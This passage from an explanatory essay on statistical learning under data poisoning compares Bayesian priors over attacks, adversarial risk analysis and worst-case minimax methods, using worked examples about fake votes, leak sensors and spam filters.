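The two alternating steps also have to come from the same joint distribution. Arce and colleagues prove that Bayesian adversarial learning, a method from 2018, doesn't meet this condition. Its learner draws parameters with probability proportional to $e^{-L}$ times the prior, where $L$ is the loss on the altered data. Its attacker draws altered data with probability proportional to $e^{+L}$, reduced by a penalty for large changes. If both steps came from one joint distribution, they would depend on the combination of parameters and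 data through the same factor, but here the learner's step gives more probability to low loss and the attacker's to high loss. The method may still be useful in practice, but its samples don't come from any posterior. In the joint posterior over $\theta$, $D$ and $A$, the attacker's preferences are part of $p(A\mid D,\theta)$, and the learner must include that factor when it updates $\theta$.

Variational methods approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, fitted as closely as possible. Karakulev and colleagues use a variational method for the honesty of clients, and Arce and colleagues use one for neural networks. These methods are usually faster than sampling, but the simpler distribution can miss important dependencies between unknowns. For example, if it treats the rate and the attack as independent, it can't represent an attack that is likely at one rate and very unlikely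 at another.

A learner that can simulate an attack but has no formula for its probability can still approximate the posterior. It draws a rate, a true dataset and an attack from the prior, generates the dataset it would then observe, and keeps the draw if that dataset matches the real data. In the voting example, about one simulation in eight produces seven 0s and three 1s, and 41% of those include an attack. With larger datasets, exact matches almost never occur, so the learner has to accept near matches. Miller and Dunson point out that accepting near matches mathematically gives a coarsened posterior, though people who use simulation usually regard the coarsening as an unwanted side effect. Arce and colleagues note that simulation scales poorly as the number of input features grows.

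Attackers who optimise are the hardest to include. To model the opponent using the attacks of Naveiro and colleagues, the learner would have to work out which attack the adversary would have chosen for every true dataset it considers. Each of these calculations takes many steps, and each step needs fresh samples from a posterior, which Naveiro and colleagues already find computationally demanding for a single attack on a large model. For a language model, even one exact update of the parameters for a different candidate dataset would require another training run. The Bayesian Data Scheduler avoids this by adding random noise to each step of a single run, so that the parameters and the weights move through the posterior together. In theory they become samples from the posterior once the process has converged, but the company uses only the final one.

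## What if the prior over attacks is wrong?

A Bayesian learner that models the attacker does well on average if attacks are as common as its prior assumes and take the forms it assumes. An attacker who knows the prior can choose a different form. In the earlier example, where the true data are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the prior assumes that one value in 20 is false, usually by a wide margin. Replacing the 4 with 104 achieves little, because the learner treats the 104 as false and estimates the mean of the true data as 2.8 instead of 3. An attacker who has studied the model would replace the 4 with about 6.25. The learner assigns this value only a 9% chance of being false and estimates the mean as 3.39, which is about twice as large an error.

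The damage is limited here because the learner would distrust anything much larger. If the prior gives an attack probability zero, there may be no such limit, because the attack's posterior probability is then also zero, whatever the data look like.

A learner that knows which attacks are possible must still decide how likely each one is. In the earlier example, ten accounts cast seven 0s and three 1s, honest people vote 1 at a rate of 0.1 or 0.5, and the possible attack adds three 1s. These votes are about 2.8 times as probable with an attack as without one, so they multiply the prior odds of an attack by about 2.8, whatever those odds were.

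| Prior probability of attack | Posterior probability of attack | Estimated true share of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Raising the prior from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the estimate by more than half, and the more suspicious learner isn't necessarily safer. If nobody attacked, the true share is 0.3, and the error grows from 0.12 to 0.22. If a rival added three 0s, the true share is 3/7, and the error grows from 0.25 to 0.35. An attacker who knows a website is wary of fake praise can do more harm with fake complaints.

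Keeping the prior secret might help a little. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) points out that attackers, except perhaps insiders, almost never know everything about a system.

### When more data doesn't help

Usually a poor prior matters less and less as data accumulate. With attacks it may matter just as much after a million reports as after ten. Suppose that 30% of the reports on a website are 1s, and consider two explanations. Either nobody has interfered and honest people report 1 with probability 0.3, or honest people never report 1 and an attacker writes each report with probability 0.3, always entering a 1. Both explanations make each report a 1 with probability 0.3, independently of the others. For $n$ reports that include $s$ ones, Bayes' rule gives

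$$\frac{p(\text{attack}\mid D')}{p(\text{no attack}\mid D')}=\frac{p(\text{attack})}{p(\text{no attack})}\times\frac{0.3^{s}\,0.7^{\,n-s}}{0.3^{s}\,0.7^{\,n-s}}=\frac{p(\text{attack})}{p(\text{no attack})}.$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds for every $n$, so two learners that start with different attack probabilities will never agree, however many reports they read. A learner that starts with an attack probability of 0.2 stays there and estimates the honest rate as 0.24, while one that starts at 0.5 stays there and estimates it as 0.15.

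The ten votes did carry some evidence, but only because that learner assumed that the honest rate was 0.1 or 0.5 and that an attacker would add exactly three votes. Allowing more possibilities removes most of this evidence. Let $\theta$ be the honest rate and suppose an attacker supplies an unknown fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reports, all of them 1s. The observed share is then $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\theta$, which equals 0.3 whenever

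$$\theta=\frac{0.3-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

So $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 0.3. If the learner starts with uniform priors on $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and on $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, its posterior for $\theta$ settles at a mean of 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.09. More reports of the same kind won't narrow this posterior. Data can rule out values outside the candidate set, but how the learner divides its belief within the set may depend entirely on the prior. This learner still remains unsure, whereas one that ignored attacks would become certain that the rate was 0.3.

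### Evidence that breaks the tie

A few trusted reports can help determine whether there was an attack, even when a million ordinary ones can't. Suppose the website picks ten honest people at random, confirms who they are, and finds that all ten report 0. Under the attack explanation, honest people never report 1, so this result was certain. If they instead report 1 with probability 0.3, the probability of ten 0s is $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.028. The result therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 35, which raises the two learners' probabilities of an attack from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.90 and 0.97. A single trusted 1 would have ruled out the attack explanation.

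The trusted people have to resemble the other honest people. If the website can only verify university staff, ten 0s may just show what university staff think.

A digital signature proves which source sent a report, though not that the report is true. If each source reports more than once, signatures can also help the learner distinguish an attack from ordinary errors. Suppose that ten sensors each test a pipe for leaks twice. Three report a leak both times, and seven report none both times. One explanation is that all the sensors are honest but unreliable, and each reading reports a leak with probability 0.3. The other is that honest sensors never report a leak, and an attacker controls each sensor with probability 0.3 and makes it report a leak every time. The signed reports are about 450 times as probable under an attack, because each sensor's two readings agree. Without signatures, the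 learner would have only the totals, six reports of a leak and fourteen of none, which are just 1.4 times as probable under an attack.

This works because honest readings would vary from one test to the next. But honest people asked twice whether they liked a film will mostly give the same answer, so their consistency isn't evidence of an attack.

Repeated contact also lets a learner find out what kind of opponent it has. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest starting with a prior over several models of the opponent and giving more weight to those that predict its moves correctly. They tried a simpler version in repeated games of Chicken, where each player prefers to stand firm while the other yields, but both lose heavily if neither yields. A player that estimated its opponent's habits from past moves reached its preferred outcome. When both players ignored each other's habits, learning converged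 badly. But players of Chicken can see each other's moves. A learner with poisoned data doesn't see the attack, so it needs something that later reveals the truth, such as an audit or the outcome of an event it forecast.

Without such a check, repetition can strengthen a mistaken belief. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) gives an example in which a learner assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two hypotheses about how to evaluate a body of testimony. Each new piece of testimony has probability 0.8 under the favoured hypothesis and 0.2 under the other. One piece raises the favoured hypothesis's probability to 0.86, and a second raises it to 0.96, though nobody has checked either piece.

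### Asking what the attacker wants

If the data can't correct the prior, it's worth some effort to choose a good one. Game theory would predict the attack from the attacker's aims and beliefs, but it usually assumes that both sides know these. In the journal version of their paper, published in 2023, Rios Insua and colleagues reject this assumption as unrealistic in security. Their alternative is adversarial risk analysis, in which the learner treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as unknown and gives them a probability distribution $F$. For poisoning, the prior over attacks is then

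$$p(A\mid D)=\Pr_{(U,P)\sim F}\Big[A=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb E_{P}\big[U(L(a(D)),a)\big]\Big],$$

where $U$ is what the attacker values, including the cost of the attack, and $P$ is what it believes about the learner. In practice, the learner draws many imaginary attackers from $F$ and works out the best attack for each. The prior probability of an attack is the share of these attackers who would choose it.

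Suppose the only likely attacker is a video's publisher, and three fake accounts cost 30 euros. The learner's prior over the value of a recommendation to the publisher is uniform between 0 and 200 euros. The learner also assigns equal probability to the publisher expecting the fakes to raise the chance of a recommendation by 20 or by 50 percentage points. At 20 points, the fakes are worth buying if a recommendation is worth more than 150 euros, which has a probability of 25%. At 50 points, the threshold is 60 euros, and the probability is 70%. The prior probability of an attack is the average of the two, 47.5%.

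If the website makes accounts three times as expensive, the same calculation gives 5%. With the same ten votes, the estimated true share rises from 0.09 to 0.26. The publisher has no reason to add 0s, but a rival might, so guarding against rivals requires modeling them too.

The publisher's expectations depend on what it thinks the learner will do, which depends in turn on what the learner expects from the publisher. Rios Insua and colleagues follow this regress until the learner runs out of information, and then use a deliberately vague distribution. The regress therefore still ends in a guess, but much of the analysis concerns things one can investigate, such as the price of fake accounts.

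In one reported test of spam filters, the spammers altered incoming mail but not the training data. When they added a harmless word to their messages, the share of spam that an ordinary filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. A filter that modelled the spammers missed only 18%. But the spammers used the kind of attack that this filter was built to expect, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

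Some experiments by Arce and colleagues come closer, though they also concern test-time attacks. The researchers trained image classifiers on a mixture of 40% unattacked and 60% attacked images, then tested them on attacks twice as strong. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers got 79% of the attacked images right, compared with 73% for adversarial training and 44% for no defence. In a similar test on house prices, the model trained on a mixture had larger errors than the undefended model under three of the four attacks, although it assigned better probabilities under all four.

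### The least favourable prior

A more cautious learner can choose the prior that makes its own task hardest. Take a finite list of scenarios $s$, each consisting of a true dataset and an attack, and let $\ell(L,s)$ be the loss of learner $L$ in scenario $s$. Suppose that the possible outputs form a closed, bounded and convex set, and that the loss is a continuous and convex function of the output. Then

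$$\min_L\max_s\,\ell(L,s)\;=\;\min_L\max_{\pi}\sum_s\pi(s)\,\ell(L,s)\;=\;\max_{\pi}\min_L\sum_s\pi(s)\,\ell(L,s),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all priors on the scenarios. The expression on the left is the best possible worst-case guarantee. It equals the one in the middle because an average can't exceed the largest loss, while a prior can put all its weight on the worst scenario. The equality between the middle and the right is the minimax theorem. For classifiers, whose outputs don't form a convex set, the theorem still holds if the learner may choose among finitely many outputs at random.

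The prior that attains the maximum on the right is called the least favourable prior. A worst-case learner is also a Bayesian learner for this prior. With squared error, the Bayesian answer is unique for every dataset that can occur under this prior, so the two learners give the same answer on those datasets.

In the ten-account example, suppose an attacker may have added up to three votes of either kind. Given the ten votes, the true share can be as low as 0 and as high as 3/7. If the learner assigns probability $q$ to 3/7 and $1-q$ to 0, its best answer is the mean, and its expected squared error is the variance, $q(1-q)(3/7)^2$. The variance is largest at $q=1/2$, where the best answer is 3/14, the same as the worst-case learner's. No prior over shares from 0 to 3/7 has a larger variance.

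Few people would believe this prior, because it gives no probability to a true share of 0.3, which means being certain that somebody attacked. Tenka's *Bayes in the Tropics* describes Abraham Wald's minimax framework as a way to derive a prior from a cost function. Such a prior depends on how bad each mistake is and which attacks are possible, but not on how likely the attacks are.

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves a related equality for test-time attacks on classifiers. The equality implies that certain attacks are the strongest possible against every optimal classifier, which may explain why an attack designed for one model often works against another.

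### Several priors at once

A learner can also try a range of priors and see how much the estimate varies. If the attack that adds three 1s has a prior probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the estimated true share lies between 0.14 and 0.23. A website that recommends videos with a true share above 0.1 would make the same decision under every prior in this range. With a threshold of 0.2, the decision depends on the prior, so the website should verify some votes before deciding.

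If the learner has to give one number, it can choose the one with the smallest expected error under the worst prior in the range. For squared error, this is 0.15, halfway between the two possible true shares, 0 and 0.3. It is also the Bayesian answer for a prior attack probability of about 0.26, the least favourable in the range. If the learner instead allows every prior over additions of up to three votes, the estimates again cover the whole interval from 0 to 3/7, and the best single answer is again 3/14.

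Statisticians did much of their work on such methods between 1980 and 2000. Rios Insua and colleagues note that the work on uncertain likelihoods, which is the most relevant to attacks, dealt with random or imprecise errors rather than deliberate ones.

The range should include only priors that someone might hold before seeing the data. Suppose that 30 of 100 reports are 1s. If a learner moved a thousandth of its prior probability to an attacker who always submits exactly this sequence, that attack would have a posterior probability of almost 1, because honest reporting at a rate of 0.3 produces the sequence with a probability of about $3\times10^{-27}$. *Comments on “When Bayesian Inference Shatters”?*, a forum discussion, includes a similar example, in which someone generates a million random digits and then constructs a prior that makes those digits evidence for God. The commenter thinks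 something has gone wrong there, but not with Bayesian inference.

### Ordinary updating as a game

Even a Bayesian who ignores attackers is, in a sense, playing against one. Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, show that Bayesian updating solves a game against an adversary who changes the learner's loss function, and that the prior sets the adversary's costs. To see how, let $\pi$ now be the prior over the parameters and let $\ell(\theta)=-\log p(D'\mid\theta)$ measure how badly $\theta$ fits the observed data. The ordinary posterior is the distribution $\rho$ that minimises

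$$\mathbb E_{\rho}[\ell(\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi).$$

The KL term is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and it can itself be written as the result of a maximisation:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\sup_{g}\Big\{\mathbb E_\rho[g(\theta)]-\log\mathbb E_\pi\big[e^{g(\theta)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary adds $g(\theta)$ to the loss at each parameter setting and incurs a penalty of $\log\mathbb E_\pi[e^{g}]$, where $\pi$ is the prior. The penalty for raising the loss is small at settings that are improbable under the prior and large at probable ones, so the learner protects itself by not moving too far from the prior.

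Suppose the learner sees the ten votes, ignores attacks, and gives the rates 0.1 and 0.5 equal prior probability. The loss is 2.86 at a rate of 0.1 and 2.14 at a rate of 0.5. The adversary lowers the loss at 0.1 by 0.42 and raises the loss at 0.5 by 0.29. Both losses become 2.44, so the learner gains nothing by moving probability from one rate to the other. If the learner uses the ordinary posterior, with probabilities 0.33 and 0.67, the adversary can't do better either.

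Husain and Knoblauch conclude that Bayes-like procedures are adversarially robust. This robustness doesn't extend to poisoned data, because the adversary in their game changes the loss function, not the data. The prior also limits how much that adversary can gain. If two rates are equally probable, adding 100 to the loss at one of them incurs a penalty of 99.3, so the adversary gains at most 0.7. In the earlier example with 1,000 reports, deleting 300 of the 600 1s shifts the difference in loss between rates of 0.6 and 0.43 by about 100, and the poisoner incurs no such penalty. The learner in that example updated correctly on the reports it received and became almost certain of a false conclusion.

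### Putting the worst case inside a posterior

Some methods include a stronger adversary in the posterior. Arce and colleagues consider an attacker who always makes the most harmful allowed change to each input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. If the learner keeps a full posterior instead of a single best estimate, that posterior is proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i\max_{z\text{ near }x_i}\ell_\theta(z,y_i)\Big).$$

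*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) had already proposed a posterior of this form. That posterior needs a limit on how far each input can move, but no probabilities for different attacks. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the usual minimax problem by using a milder adversary, which chooses its attack by a Bayesian method instead of always taking the worst one.

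A game and a posterior can't always be combined consistently. As the last section noted, Arce and colleagues proved that no joint posterior has both of the conditional distributions in Bayesian Adversarial Learning, a method that Nanyang Ye and Zhanxing Zhu published in 2018. For example, suppose there are two parameter settings and two altered datasets, all equally likely apart from the effect of the loss. The loss is 0 if the setting matches the dataset and 1 if it doesn't. In any joint distribution, the product of the probabilities of the two matching pairs, divided by the product for the two mismatched pairs, is a single ratio that both conditional distributions must share. The learner's conditional distribution favors a good fit and makes this ratio $e^2$, or about 7.4, but the adversary's favors a bad fit and makes it $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so no joint distribution has both.

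### The worst case or the average?

The argument for worst-case learning is strongest when a single opponent can study the learner and needs to succeed only once. Such an opponent will look for attacks that the prior underrates, and how often other people have attacked in the past may be a poor guide to what this one will do. If the attack looks the same as honest behaviour in the data, the learner won't discover its mistake. A worst-case guarantee needs no attack probabilities and holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm. *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, a forum post, accepts that Bayesian updating is optimal when its assumptions hold and the computation is feasible. It defends other methods on the grounds that they can work under weaker assumptions, including adversarial ones.

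A Bayesian can reply that a worst-case learner also relies on a guess about the budget. We can't tell from the ten votes whether the limit should be two fakes or three. If a learner assumes at most two fakes, it answers 0.25 and guarantees an error of at most 0.125. But if all three 1s are fake, its error is 0.25.

Caution also increases error when attacks are rare. If the attack that adds three 1s has a prior probability of 1% and no other attack is possible, the Bayesian answers 0.29. The worst-case answer of 0.21 has 3.5 times the expected squared error of the Bayesian's. A website that makes millions of such estimates and regularly checks a random sample of accounts can estimate the attack rate well enough to benefit from using it.

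A learner can also limit the harm from a bad prior by choosing the answer with the smallest expected error among those whose worst-case error is acceptable. If the website accepts an error of at most 0.25 and assumes at most three added votes, any answer from 0.18 to 0.25 is acceptable given the ten votes. Bayesians with prior attack probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 would answer 0.26, 0.18 and 0.08 without this limit, and 0.25, 0.18 and 0.18 with it.
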